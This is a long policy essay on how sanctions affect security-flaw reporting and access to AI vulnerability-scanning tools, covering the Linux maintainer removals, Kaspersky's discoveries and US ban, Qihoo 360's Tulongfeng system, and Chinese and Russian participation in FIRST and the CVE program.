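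The Russian programmer Igor Pavlov has developed 7-Zip, a free program for compressing files, since 1999. People have downloaded it hundreds of millions of times. In 2024 the security company Trend Micro found that Russian criminals were using a flaw in 7-Zip against Ukrainian organizations. The flaw let files in an archive avoid the warning that Windows shows for downloads from the internet. Trend Micro told Pavlov about it on October 1, and he released a fix on November 30. 7-Zip doesn't update itself, so users had to download the new version.

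Anchore's *easyjson and foreign influence should we panic* argues that fast-glob and easyjson attract attention because their owners don't hide where they are. Anchore, which sells software security tools, looked at a group of widely used JavaScript projects and found that only one, Meta's React, gave a real location. Spies would presumably hide theirs. The person who slipped a back door into the compression tool xz in 2024 used the name Jia Tan and spent about two years earning the original maintainer's trust. Nobody has publicly established which country Jia Tan worked for. A nationality check would have had only a name and some time stamps to go on, and both are easy to fake.

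### The Linux removals

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, runs most of the world's servers and many of its routers. A file called MAINTAINERS lists who looks after each part, so programmers know where to send bug reports and proposed changes. On October 18, 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior developers, posted a patch to this file titled "MAINTAINERS: Remove some entries due to various compliance requirements". The patch's only other explanation was that the entries could return "if sufficient documentation is provided".

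The patch removed 11 people. It deleted 21 entries and took one name out of each of five others. Ten of the 11 had email addresses ending in .ru. The other was Serge Semin, who was listed in eight entries and was the only person listed in five of them. Some of his entries covered Russian Baikal chips, but others covered components from the American company Synopsys.

Other developers noticed within days. Geert Uytterhoeven (2024) called the message "very vague" and asked what the requirements were and which documents would satisfy them. He feared it would allow further abuse. Mingcong Bai (2024) published a private answer from Kroah-Hartman because he thought the discussion belonged in public. Kexy Biscuit (2024) proposed reversing the patch and complained that nobody had reviewed it on the mailing list before it went in with a batch of unrelated changes.

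Linus Torvalds (2024), who created Linux and has the final word on the kernel, said on October 23 that the change was "not getting reverted". He blamed Russian troll factories for much of the protest and said that the requirements were "not just a US thing". He added that he was Finnish, and asked whether people had expected him to support Russian aggression. When Peter Cai asked whether a nondisclosure agreement kept him from naming the countries involved, Torvalds said no, but added that he wasn't a lawyer and wouldn't discuss what lawyers had told the maintainers.

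Most objections on the list concerned the secrecy. Cai (2024) replied that he had been asking about transparency, not law, and that "our lawyer didn't ok this" would have been a perfectly good answer. Yao Zi (2024), a new volunteer, wrote that quietly taking away people's right to maintain their own code weakened trust in the senior maintainers.

James Bottomley (2024), another senior kernel developer, gave the explanation on October 24, after Semin had posted a farewell message. He summarized the legal advice: anyone whose employer was on the US Treasury's list of blocked persons, or belonged to a company on it, could not be in the MAINTAINERS file, and other developers would be restricted in working with them. Semin's employer was on the list. Bottomley apologized for how the matter had been handled, thanked Semin for his work and offered him a place in the kernel's credits file. He said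 the project couldn't ignore US law because all of the Linux infrastructure and many of the maintainers were in the United States.

heise online's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* concluded that the developers had lost their posts because of their employers, and that this settled the accusation of a general suspicion against Russians. That seems too generous. Three of the 11 had ordinary mail.ru addresses, which LWN's *Comments on "Several Russian developers lose kernel maintainership status"* includes a reader comparing to a German's GMX address, because nearly everyone in Russia has one. One of the 11, Abylay Ospan, was back in the file by early November. It looks as though Kroah-Hartman removed people who seemed to be linked to Russia and left it to them to show that their employers weren't blocked.

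### What the removal changed

The 11 lost their formal role as listed maintainers, who receive other people's patches and bug reports and are expected to discuss them. An LWN reader suggested that this role might matter legally, because an American with a patch has to contact the maintainer, while a Russian who posts a patch to a public mailing list isn't asking anyone in particular for help.

Their code stayed in Linux. Bottomley hoped that removing their names would satisfy the Treasury without anyone having to remove existing patches too. The former maintainers could still read and copy the kernel and post changes in public. The removal did not involve searching their code for back doors. For someone worried about sabotage by Semin, the only gain would have been that another person now had to approve his future work.

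The removal may have made some flaws harder to fix, at least for a while. Someone who found a mistake in the Synopsys code that Semin had maintained alone no longer had a named expert to write to. According to a reader's reply to mb (2024), other developers soon submitted new entries, without the removed maintainers, for some of the drivers, and Kroah-Hartman approved them. The kernel could cope with the loss because it has thousands of contributors and several layers of reviewers, while fast-glob has only one maintainer.

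### What American developers may discuss

In January 2025 the Linux Foundation, the American nonprofit that supports the Linux kernel, published guidance on US Treasury sanctions. *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* warns that developers can break these rules without knowing they exist, and that the Treasury has never clearly said how they apply to open source. The foundation's advice is therefore an interpretation of the law.

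Most sanctions programs exempt "informational materials", and the foundation thinks existing source code generally counts. An American maintainer who receives an unsolicited patch from a blocked company's developer can review, change and add it to the project. She shouldn't discuss it with him, help him diagnose the problem or ask for a better version, since that could count as providing a service to his employer. She would also have trouble accepting a patch that mainly helps the employer's products, such as a driver for its own processor. Sending the patch from another person's account doesn't remove these restrictions. Projects that require contributors to sign a license agreement can't accept patches from a blocked company at all.

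This advice suits a finished fix better than one still in progress. If the reviewer sees that a fix for a memory error misses a case, she has to correct it herself, even though the author probably knows the code better. She also can't ask him whether the same mistake appears elsewhere.

US sanctions don't apply to every Russian. Slashdot's *US Blocks Open Source 'Help' From These Countries* lists Russia alongside Iran and North Korea, but the sanctions on Russia are narrower than those on Iran. The US embargo on Iran covers almost the whole country, while in Russia the Treasury has blocked particular people and companies and banned certain kinds of trade. A developer in Kazan who works for an unlisted company isn't blocked. However, in 2024 the Treasury barred Americans from providing IT consulting to anyone in Russia, and a cautious lawyer might ask whether a long discussion of a patch counts.

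Whether sanctions apply to VK is less clear. Tech Newsday calls it a sanctioned company, but Hunted Labs writes only that Russian state-owned entities control it and that one of its leaders is under American and European sanctions. The Treasury's test is based on ownership, not management, so an American who wants to discuss an easyjson bug with its maintainers would first have to find out who owns VK. The lawyer Heather Meeker says in the Slashdot piece that smaller companies usually ignore such rules because they lack the resources to analyze them.

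Chinese maintainers face fewer obstacles. Huawei is on the Commerce Department's Entity List but not the Treasury's list, and the foundation says the Treasury's sanctions don't affect companies in that position. Huawei engineers can therefore keep reviewing Linux patches in public with Americans. Sharing an unpublished Linux flaw with them is more difficult, because the export exemption for flaw reports to Huawei covers only flaws in Huawei's own products.

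### Applying for the AI tools

Anthropic and OpenAI both invite open-source maintainers into their programs, but a maintainer's address can rule out an application before anyone looks at the project. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, China or Iran, so Malinochkin would apparently be ineligible from the start, even though Defense Access has no country list of its own. OpenAI's supported countries don't include Russia or China either, and Russians would struggle to pay for the plan that Daybreak Blue requires, since Visa and Mastercard suspended business in Russia in 2022.

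These rules depend on where people live and who owns their employer, not on their citizenship. A Russian maintainer who has moved to Berlin can apply. The June 2026 order against Anthropic would have excluded both her and German citizens.

As a Glasswing partner, the Linux Foundation can already scan public code like fast-glob. Lending its access to a maintainer in Moscow would defeat Anthropic's country rule. It could more easily share its findings, which Glasswing partners may now do, and the main limit would be the foundation's own sanctions advice. That advice covers code contributed by blocked developers, not flaw reports sent to them. A report that is already public probably counts as informational material, but one written privately for a blocked company's engineer might not.

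The table gives a rough reading of these rules for an American who has found a flaw.

| Maintainer | Send a private report? | Discuss the fix? | Could the maintainer apply for the AI tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Russia, employer not blocked | Probably | Probably, with some doubt about the IT consulting ban | No |
| Lives in Russia, works for a blocked company | Unclear | Not without a license | No |
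| Lives in Iran | Unclear | Probably needs a license | No |
| Lives in China, employer on no list | Yes | Yes | No |
| Russian citizen in Germany, employer not blocked | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Treasury can make exceptions to sanctions. In 2021 it licensed GitHub, the American site where much open-source work happens, to serve developers in Iran. A general license for reporting and discussing flaws in open-source code would remove most of the uncertainty shown in the table, and would help American users of that code at least as much as the maintainers.

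### Who should fix the code

Sending the finding to the maintainer is usually the fastest way to get a fix to everyone. Malinochkin knows fast-glob, and once he publishes a new version, the projects that depend on it can get the fix through their normal updates. The Russian security services could demand the report from him, but it would only save them from searching code they can already scan.

A lone maintainer in any country may not want the work of handling security reports. Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained libxml2, a library that many programs use to read structured data, decided to stop honoring embargoes and deadlines. LWN reports that he would rather treat security flaws like any other bug, making them public as soon as someone reports them and fixing them when somebody has time. Some of the reports he received came from Positive Technologies, a Russian security company that the US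 Treasury sanctioned in 2021. If an AI company sent such a maintainer 50 findings, he could make all 50 flaws public before anyone had fixed them.

A trusted co-maintainer in another country could take over much of this work. She could get access to the AI tools, discuss findings with Americans, and write and publish the fix, which her Russian colleague would see when everyone else did. Linux developers did something similar. Semin was listed with Thomas Bogendoerfer as a maintainer of the core code for MIPS, a family of processors, and Bogendoerfer stayed on. But the arrangement has to exist before the emergency, and the person who controls the project has to agree to it. Only Malinochkin can give somebody else the right to publish fast-glob under that name, unless the site that distributes it takes the package away from him. He might welcome the help, or reasonably resent being asked because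 of where he lives.

A co-maintainer is probably the best solution for a blocked maintainer, as long as she writes the fixes herself. If she only passes messages between him and American engineers, the foundation's warning about indirect contributions would apply.

Open-source licenses, including those of fast-glob and easyjson, also let anyone *fork* a project, which means copying the code and developing the copy separately. Getting people to use the fork is much harder. The security company Snyk has a fork of fast-glob with about 10,500 downloads a week, according to DepScope's *@snyk/fast-glob*, or roughly one for every 6,700 downloads of the original. DepScope lists another fork with 247. An easyjson fork by the company VividCortex hasn't changed since December 2020, while VK's developers last updated the original in March 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. These forks weren't necessarily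 meant to replace the originals, so the numbers don't show that a well-funded replacement would fail, but they do suggest that making a fork available isn't enough to attract many users.

Many programs contain fast-glob only because some other component needs it, so their developers can't easily switch to a fork on their own. A fork also has to copy every later fix made to fast-glob, or it becomes more dangerous than the original. And a new name can confuse people. In August 2026 someone published a package called fast-glob-fast, which named Malinochkin's project as its source. OSV's *MAL-2026-14177* (2026) reports that the package, once installed, tampered with the list of keys that allow logins to the user's computer.

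A fork makes more sense for a large organization that controls its own supply of software. The Defense Department distributes fast-glob through Iron Bank, its collection of vetted packages, so it could scan the code with a model like Mythos, keep a repaired copy there and review each new version from Malinochkin before accepting it. The department should still send him the repairs, because the American hospitals and banks that use fast-glob get their copies from him.

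## Kaspersky as defender and suspected intelligence channel

A camera maker can do useful work with an AI model that examines only its own code, but that limit would rule out much of what a security company does. Antivirus software reads the files on customers' computers, and security researchers study flaws in products made by Apple, Google and Microsoft. Kaspersky, based in Moscow, has done this work since 1997. Its discoveries have made American phones and browsers safer, but the US government has banned its software.

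Kaspersky could probably supply the proof of standing that Anthropic wants from testing firms applying for Red Team Access. It has the right to assign CVE numbers, and Apple and Google have credited it with finding flaws. But Anthropic doesn't serve Russia, so an application would fail.

### Attacks on iPhones and Chrome

Kaspersky (2026) says it was monitoring its own office Wi-Fi in 2023 when it discovered that someone had been attacking the iPhones of dozens of its employees, in a campaign it named Operation Triangulation. The company's researchers Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) explain that the attack used four zero-days. It began with an iMessage attachment that the phone processed without showing the owner anything. A flaw in Apple's handling of fonts let the attachment run code, and a second flaw gave access to the phone's entire memory. The third involved undocumented hardware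 in Apple's chips, which the attackers used to bypass the protection on the most sensitive parts of that memory. They then opened an invisible browser window and used the fourth flaw, in Safari, before installing spyware.

Apple fixed the flaws, which benefited many people besides Kaspersky's staff. Sophos' *Apple patch fixes zero-day kernel hole reported by Kaspersky* notes that Apple also fixed the second flaw on Macs and Apple Watches, although it had mentioned attacks only on older iPhone software.

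Russia's government blamed the United States for the campaign, according to The Record's *Apple addresses two zero-days exploited in Operation Triangulation spyware campaign*. The FSB security service made the accusation on the day Kaspersky first published its findings. It also claimed that Apple had helped, which Apple denied. Kaspersky itself did not blame any country. The timing suggests some contact between the company and the FSB, though a company in any country might call its own security service after finding foreign spyware on its phones.

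The fixes turned out to matter again in March 2026, when Google and the security company iVerify described Coruna, a kit for attacking iPhones. Kaspersky compared the code and concluded that the same author had written the kernel exploits used in Coruna and Triangulation. *Coruna*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes how attackers had used the kit on booby-trapped websites in Ukraine and to make money in China. An iPhone owner in Kyiv who had installed Apple's 2023 updates was therefore safe from part of the kit thanks to a Russian company. Coruna also contains exploits for other flaws, including two kernel exploits written after Triangulation became public.

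Kaspersky made its best-known Chrome discovery in March 2025, when its software caught attackers who had emailed people invitations to a Russian policy forum, the Primakov Readings. One click on the link infected the computer. The flaw, CVE-2025-2783, let the attackers escape Chrome's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. Kaspersky reported it on March 20, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Chrome Zero-Day Vulnerability of the Year* (2025), and Google released a fix five days later. The attack also needed a second exploit, which Kaspersky never obtained. Its researchers wrote on Securelist that getting it would have meant waiting for new attacks and putting users at risk.

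Kaspersky said the targets were Russian media outlets, schools and government bodies. The fix, however, went to everyone who used Chrome on Windows. The Dutch government's cybersecurity center, NCSC (2025), cited Kaspersky's analysis in its warning, although the government had decided in 2018 to stop using the company's antivirus. Kaspersky later connected the campaign to tools from Memento Labs, an Italian spyware company, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited in Attacks by Mem3nt0 mori*.

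By the end of 2023, Kaspersky had reported more than thirty zero-days in Adobe, Apple, Google and Microsoft products that attackers were already exploiting. Its recent findings mostly concern victims outside the West. In October 2026 it described an attack on a modified version of Windows 10 that only government bodies in one unnamed Asian country use. The malware waited 20 to 40 minutes before contacting its server and, if it got no valid answer, about a day before trying again, so brief network monitoring could miss it (CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» обнаружила целевую атаку на Windows-устройства в государственных учреждениях в Азии* (2026)). In November it published an analysis of attacks on educational organizations in Africa and Latin America. A language model on the attackers' server chose the commands and their order, and the malware on the victims' computers only carried them out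 (Centrum.cz's *Šéf Kaspersky přiznal omyl*). A December report covered spying tools used in Russia and Belarus, according to CNews.

Kaspersky found the iPhone and Chrome flaws by catching attacks in progress, and a model like Mythos can't replace that. Such a model could help researchers analyze a captured exploit faster, but capturing one requires software or sensors where the attackers strike. Kaspersky therefore sees the most attacks where it has the most customers. It has published research on Russian-speaking hacking groups such as Turla as well as on Western spies, but outsiders can't tell what it has found and withheld.

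### Secret files on a Kaspersky server

In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen secret National Security Agency files from a home computer in the United States. The hackers had apparently found the files through the computer's Kaspersky antivirus program. The first reports called the computer's owner a contractor, but later ones identified him as Nghia Pho, an NSA employee who had been taking classified material home for years. In 2018 a court sentenced him to five and a half years in prison.

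Days after the first report, the New York Times added that Israeli intelligence had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian government hackers use the company's software to search computers for the code names of American intelligence programs. Israel then warned the United States. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, and neither government has published the evidence. Kaspersky had disclosed in 2015 that a sophisticated intruder had been in its network, which is consistent with the reported Israeli break-in but doesn't confirm what the Israelis saw.

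In Kaspersky's account, its antivirus detected NSA-linked hacking tools on an American home computer in 2014. The owner had switched the program off to install a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, which came with a back door, and later switched it back on and ran a scan. The program flagged a compressed archive as suspicious and uploaded it for analysis, as it would with any suspected new malware. An analyst found source code and classified documents inside and told Eugene Kaspersky, the founder and chief executive, who ordered the archive deleted. The company says it gave the files to nobody and that other hackers could have reached the computer through the back door.

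This is a plausible explanation of how the files reached the company, since other antivirus programs upload suspicious files too. Outsiders can't verify the deletion. The two stories could both be true, because Russian spies could have been using Kaspersky's network without its management knowing.

The public evidence proves that secret American files reached a Kaspersky server, but not that the company passed them on or helped anyone search for them. Those allegations may well be true, given how specific the Israeli account is, but they rest on anonymous sources.

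Kaspersky's technical capability is much easier to establish. In September 2024, shortly before the company had to stop serving Americans, its software removed itself from many customers' computers and installed a different antivirus program, UltraAV. Kaspersky had arranged the transfer with UltraAV's owner and emailed customers about it, yet many were surprised to find a program they hadn't chosen. Kaspersky did this to help its customers, but it could use the same access to install something harmful.

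A criminal case from 2026 adds little to the evidence of misuse. American prosecutors accuse Denis Obrezko, a Russian, of hacking for the Russian government. He has pleaded not guilty. Obrezko worked at Kaspersky from 2017 to 2019, according to a Reuters investigation relayed by Politis' *Αποκλειστικό Reuters*, and prosecutors say he spent five years at the FSB before joining the company. But the alleged hacking began in 2023, after he had left, and Reuters couldn't establish what he had done at Kaspersky. The company said the charges had nothing to do with his work there, according to Newsbeast's *Reuters*. American security companies hire former NSA staff too. Still, Obrezko's career shows how easily people can move between a security company and a spy agency, taking their knowledge of flaws with them.

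### From a removal order to a ban

In September 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to find Kaspersky products on their networks within 30 days and to begin removing them within 90. Congress then banned the products throughout the federal government, starting in October 2018.

Kaspersky sued over both measures and lost. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2018 that Congress had acted lawfully to protect government computers and had not singled out the company for punishment, which the Constitution forbids. The court didn't have to find that Kaspersky had spied on anyone, only that Congress had reason to see a risk.

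Private customers could still buy the software until 2024. On June 20 of that year, the Commerce Department announced a nationwide ban, the first under a 2019 executive order on foreign technology, according to International Trade Insights (2024). Kaspersky could not sign new American customers from July 20 or send updates to existing ones from September 29. The company began closing its US operations in July.

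Commerce gave three reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination*:

- **Russian jurisdiction.** Kaspersky "must comply with any Russian government request for assistance or information". The company did not dispute that it has to comply with FSB requests.
- **Access to customer data.** Kaspersky and some of its employees "necessarily gain access to sensitive U.S. person data", because antivirus software works at the core of the operating system. A cloud service built into it also sends suspicious files and details of the computer to the company.
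- **Ability to alter software.** The products give Russia the "capability and opportunity to install malicious software". Kaspersky could also hold back the updates that let the software recognize new threats.

All three concern what Russia could do. The public text cites Russia's record of hacking but gives no example of the FSB using Kaspersky's software, and the appendix with Commerce's detailed answers to the company is confidential. Commerce also said the quality of the antivirus was irrelevant, since a product can protect individual customers and still endanger the country.

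The ban exempts Kaspersky's threat intelligence, training and advice, as long as they are purely informational or educational. Americans may therefore still read its research on how attackers work, but they may not run its programs. This distinction seems sensible because Google can check a report on a Chrome flaw for itself, while people who run an antivirus program have to trust it every day.

The update cutoff also has a drawback. Commerce, which had worried that Kaspersky might withhold updates from Americans, barred the company from sending them any after giving customers about three months to switch. In November 2026, Kaspersky fixed a flaw in its own antivirus that attackers could exploit without a password on three operating systems. Antipov reported that the company distributed the fix through its ordinary virus database updates. Americans who still have an old copy of an affected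 program can't legally get that fix from Kaspersky and should remove the program.

Few allied governments banned private sales of Kaspersky software. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in 2017 against using Russian antivirus on systems that handle national-security secrets, but it didn't tell the public to stop using Kaspersky. The European Commission said in 2019 that it had no evidence of problems with the products. Germany's cybersecurity agency warned against them in March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, because Moscow could force the company to attack its customers or use the company to attack them without its knowledge. Australia ordered its own agencies to remove the software in 2025.

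Britain and Australia belong to the Five Eyes and presumably had access to much of the American intelligence. Their more limited measures suggest that the secret evidence wasn't overwhelming, or that the two governments thought spies were unlikely to care about most home users' files. Either way, the American government accepted less risk than they did.

### Swiss servers and outside auditors

Kaspersky launched its Global Transparency Initiative in 2017 to try to answer the suspicions. The company moved the processing and storage of suspicious files from users in many countries, including the United States, to Zurich. It opened centers where governments and business customers could inspect its source code, updates and detection rules. It also hired outside auditors to check how it developed and released its virus databases.

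Each measure deals with part of the problem. Storing data in Switzerland makes it harder for Russian police to seize a server, but the US Commerce Department pointed out that employees in Russia could still have access over the network. Kaspersky could also change the software to send data somewhere else. An auditor can confirm that the company follows its own rules, but managers can change those rules at any time.

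Code review is the most useful of the three, but the product changes too quickly for occasional inspections to be enough. Commerce noted that the rules for choosing which files to examine can change daily, so an inspector who approved everything on Monday would know little about Tuesday's version. An inspector could also mistake a deliberate flaw for an accidental one.

After the ban, Kaspersky said it had offered more, including a trusted outside party to check updates before American customers received them. This would have been a much stronger safeguard than a visit to a review center. It would not have addressed one of Commerce's worries, that Kaspersky might withhold good updates, because a reviewer can only block bad ones. Kaspersky had also proposed changes to its American operations and staff, but Commerce replied that these did little while the American business remained tied to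 the foreign one.

Commerce objected that none of the technical measures would be "completely effective" against the risk of data collection, a standard hardly any security measure could meet. Its caution was justified for power companies and defense suppliers, where one malicious update could do enormous damage. It had a weaker case for overruling a household that wanted to keep the program. The only remedy likely to satisfy Commerce was to move the software's development and control out of Russia, which would have made Kaspersky a different company.

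### Supplying software and receiving a model

Only some of Commerce's reasons for the ban apply to early access, because the ban stopped Kaspersky from supplying software to Americans, while early access would supply an American tool to Kaspersky. A login to Mythos wouldn't let anyone in Moscow read a hospital's files or withhold its virus updates, and Anthropic could monitor the account and close it. The argument about Russian jurisdiction still applies in full, because the FSB could demand the findings or the login. So does a less noticed point in the determination, that Kaspersky's global scanning "puts it at the forefront for identifying new vulnerabilities in existing software" and gives it a list of devices that run that software. Kaspersky would find more flaws with Mythos and would already know which customers had them. Few camera makers could offer a spy agency both. If the law allowed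 it, a supervised scan of Kaspersky's own antivirus would avoid most of this danger and protect the people who use the product outside the United States. Giving Kaspersky's researchers an account would not avoid the danger, since their job is to examine other companies' code.

### Qihoo 360

Chinese security companies are in much the same position as Kaspersky, and some no longer get early warnings from Microsoft because of China's reporting law. Qihoo 360, which makes one of China's most popular antivirus programs, has been on the US Entity List since 2020. It has also built a rival to Mythos.

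On June 24, 2026, 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented Tulongfeng, a system that he said had found 3,432 flaws. Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them. Reuters couldn't verify the figures, according to The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), and The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* notes the lack of independent tests. Zhou put Chinese models 20 to 30 percent behind American ones in basic ability.

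360 says it makes up for this by having many AI agents work together. They pick the riskiest parts of a program and follow data from file to file to look for a flaw. Then they set up a test environment, write an exploit and run it to confirm the flaw, according to CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026).

Zhou called this kind of AI a national strategic asset that could protect infrastructure and also give China an offensive advantage, and he compared it to nuclear deterrence. He said he fears "one-way transparency", in which Americans can scan Chinese systems for flaws while Chinese companies lack comparable tools. This is a reasonable worry for a defender, but an American reviewer who read the speech would have little reason to approve an application from his company.

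360 is giving Chinese companies first access to the tools through a partner program that Zhou compared to Glasswing. Its first members include the operating-system makers UnionTech and Kylin and the chip designers Hygon and Phytium. Western vendors are outside the program, although they may still hear about flaws in their products. Zhou said that Tulongfeng had found a five-year-old flaw in Windows, an eight-year-old one in Office and a ten-year-old one in Excel, and that Microsoft had acknowledged all three. If he is right, Microsoft's customers everywhere could benefit from the fixes.

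They may not have been the first to benefit. *让Agent挖漏洞* (李, 2026) reports that 360 has given Chinese regulators 250,000 flaws over the years. It doesn't say how many were new, or whether the regulators heard about the Microsoft flaws before Microsoft did. Microsoft should still want 360's reports, because refusing them would leave the flaws in Windows and Office, and anyone in Beijing who knew about them would still know.

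## Chinese and Russian participation in FIRST, CVE numbering and CERT cooperation

Security teams in rival states have exchanged warnings for decades, mainly through FIRST (the global association of incident response teams), the CVE program (which numbers publicly known flaws), and direct contact between national computer emergency response teams (CERTs). If one of these channels could carry reports of AI-found flaws to vendors outside the restricted programs, nobody would have to build a new one.

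### Huawei's suspension from FIRST

Since 1990, FIRST has helped teams that trace an attack to a foreign network find out whom to call there. Its members also share confidential warnings. By January 2026 it had more than 820 teams in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026).

Huawei's product security team joined FIRST in 2010. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List. FIRST suspended the company that September but did not accuse it of leaking anything. FierceTelecom reported that FIRST regretted the decision and had acted on legal advice after US export rules changed in August. According to Council on Foreign Relations (2019), the problem was that nobody knew whether the information members shared could count as a restricted technology export.

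The Commerce Department's temporary license already let Americans tell Huawei about flaws in Huawei's own products. But FIRST's members also discuss malware, attacks in progress and flaws in other companies' products, which the license didn't clearly cover. FIRST is incorporated in North Carolina, so it had little choice but to follow American law.

Huawei lost access to the discussion groups where members share details of threats, and to an automated platform for exchanging information on malware. TechNode (2019) warned that this could put a vast number of Huawei's users at risk. That seems plausible, though it would be hard to show that a particular attack happened because Huawei missed a warning.

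FIRST itself was one of the critics. It said everyone should work to "limit the impact of sanctions or export regulations on incident responders". In its annual report, FIRST (2020) complained that it had been forced to suspend "teams in good standing". The plural suggests Huawei wasn't the only team suspended. Hikvision and Dahua went onto the Entity List that October and may have been among the others, but the report doesn't name the teams.

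FIRST's public contact with China continued. The same report lists a keynote by a FIRST board member at the 2019 World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, about a month after the suspension became news.

The IEEE, an American engineering association, had a similar problem that year and resolved it within weeks. It had restricted Huawei employees from editing and reviewing papers for its journals. The South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* reported that the IEEE lifted the restrictions after the US government clarified that export controls don't apply to its publication activities. FIRST couldn't easily use that argument, because its members value the confidentiality of their exchanges.

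In 2020 Commerce made an exception that let American companies share technology with Huawei in standards bodies without a license. It has since extended the exception to other companies on the Entity List, according to NIST, the American standards agency. FIRST maintains standards, including the severity scale on which Hikvision's 2021 camera flaw scored 9.8. Huawei could arguably help with that work under the exception, but not receive private warnings about attacks, because those aren't standards.

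It is unclear whether Huawei is back in FIRST. TF-CSIRT, a European association of response teams, still listed it as "No Member" of FIRST in a record last changed in November 2025. In March 2026, *8 CSIRTs / CERTs in China*, from the tracking site Ransomware.live, took Huawei's contact details from TF-CSIRT and those of seven other Chinese teams from FIRST. By July, the site's *22 CSIRTs / CERTs in China* was taking Huawei's details from FIRST as well. FIRST may have readmitted the company in between, but the list doesn't show whether a team is active or suspended.

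TF-CSIRT rejected Huawei's applications for accreditation in 2020 and 2024, but since 2021 Huawei has been a full member of a network listed as AfricaCERT / OIC-CERT, which connects teams in African and Muslim-majority countries. Many of those countries run Huawei phone networks, so this membership may matter more to their users than Huawei's membership in FIRST.

### Russian and Belarusian members

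TF-CSIRT suspended the accreditation of Russia's RU-CERT on February 28, 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. FIRST did not suspend its Russian and Belarusian members until March 25. According to Sophos' *Russia-Ukraine war* (2022), it did so in reaction to the sanctions, while it evaluated whether those members could continue sharing threat information. FIRST opened its statement by saying it "should be an inclusive organization with broad global participation".

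Kaspersky ICS CERT, the company's team for industrial systems, was among those suspended. It said in *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) that the decision hurt the whole industry by calling "the fundamental principle of trust" into question. The complaint is fair if others had reason to trust the suspended members. But those members also included teams at Russia's central bank and at a subsidiary of the state-controlled Sberbank, and an American organization had good reason to consult its lawyers before sending them anything.

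Ransomware.live's *23 CSIRTs / CERTs in Russian Federation* shows eight Russian teams in FIRST's directory in July 2026, including Kaspersky's and RU-CERT. CovertAction Magazine, a strongly partisan outlet, named the same eight when it wrote about the suspension. FIRST therefore doesn't seem to have expelled them, but there is no public sign that it has lifted the suspension.

Trust was breaking down on the Russian side too. In March 2022, someone altered a popular JavaScript package so that it would do damage on computers in Russia and Belarus. Russia's national response center, the NKTsKI, then told developers to use only local copies of packages from before the invasion and to check any later updates for sabotage. The advice made sense after the sabotage, but a developer who followed it strictly would also have missed security fixes.

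After the suspension, Kaspersky still reported the flaws it found in the iPhone and Chrome to Apple and Google. Reporting a flaw in a single product requires only a contact address and a vendor willing to read the report.

### Who numbers the flaws

MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the CVE program with money from CISA. Organizations authorized by the program, called CNAs, assign most CVE numbers. By 2025 there were more than 400 CNAs in about 40 countries.

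At least a dozen Chinese organizations have been authorized to assign CVE numbers to software flaws: Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua, Alibaba, Xiaomi, OPPO, Vivo, Honor, Qihoo 360 and the open-source projects openEuler and OpenHarmony. Russia has far fewer, mainly Kaspersky and Yandex. The US government funds the CVE program, which lets Kaspersky assign these numbers even though the government has banned the company's antivirus software.

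A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) learns very little from the program. It gets a block of unused numbers. When someone reports a flaw in one of Hikvision's cameras, for example, Hikvision assigns it a number and, when ready to publish, fills in a public record describing the flaw and the affected versions. It doesn't see what Cisco or Microsoft will publish next month. Kaspersky and Qihoo 360 can also number some flaws they discover in other companies' products, but they already know about those flaws.

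A vendor that becomes a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) mainly gains control over the records of its own flaws. It could deny that a bug is a security flaw, or describe it so vaguely that customers can't tell whether they need the patch. A researcher who disagrees can appeal to the organization above the vendor, which for Huawei is MITRE. In April 2026, GCVE showed 65 records from Huawei over 180 days and gave the company a D on its CNA scorecard, with 57 points out of 100. Sloppy records inconvenience defenders, but they don't give anyone a means of attack.

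Advance access to other companies' flaws is far riskier than assigning CVE numbers to flaws in one's own products, as the leak from Microsoft's MAPP program showed. MAPP gave Chinese partners information about Microsoft's flaws, which they would not have needed to number flaws in their own firewalls.

### A split in the numbering system

In April 2025 the CVE program nearly lost its funding. MITRE warned the program's board that its contract would expire the next day, and CISA extended it for 11 months at the last moment. Some board members announced a foundation so that the program would no longer depend on one government. People outside the United States had seen how easily Washington could shut the program down.

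Europe already had alternatives under way. ENISA opened its own vulnerability database that May. Luxembourg's response center CIRCL started GCVE, which lets participating organizations issue numbers without asking a central authority. GCVE keeps the old CVE numbers and puts a prefix on them, so a Huawei flaw called CVE-2017-17254 is also GCVE-0-2017-17254.

China's CNVD and CNNVD and Russia's FSTEC database are much older. They assign their own numbers and often list the CVE number too. As long as they all include CVE numbers, having several databases can be useful because one can stay online when another fails.

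A flaw that has only a local number can be missed in other countries. For example, a hospital in Ohio whose scanner looks for CVE numbers won't notice a camera flaw that appears only in a Chinese database. AI will probably make this worse, since different teams will find the same flaw within days of each other and may register it in different places.

Removing Chinese vendors from the CVE program would make the problem even worse. Hikvision holds no one else's secrets, so removing it would not protect any. The company would also have less reason to describe its flaws in a form that foreign customers can use, and more of the vulnerability record would end up in databases that the Chinese state controls.

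### CNCERT/CC

China's national team, CNCERT/CC, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, though it calls itself a non-governmental organization. A foreign CERT that contacts it is therefore contacting the Chinese state. CNCERT/CC also runs the CNVD, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security. In December 2024, it publicly accused American intelligence of hacking two Chinese technology organizations.

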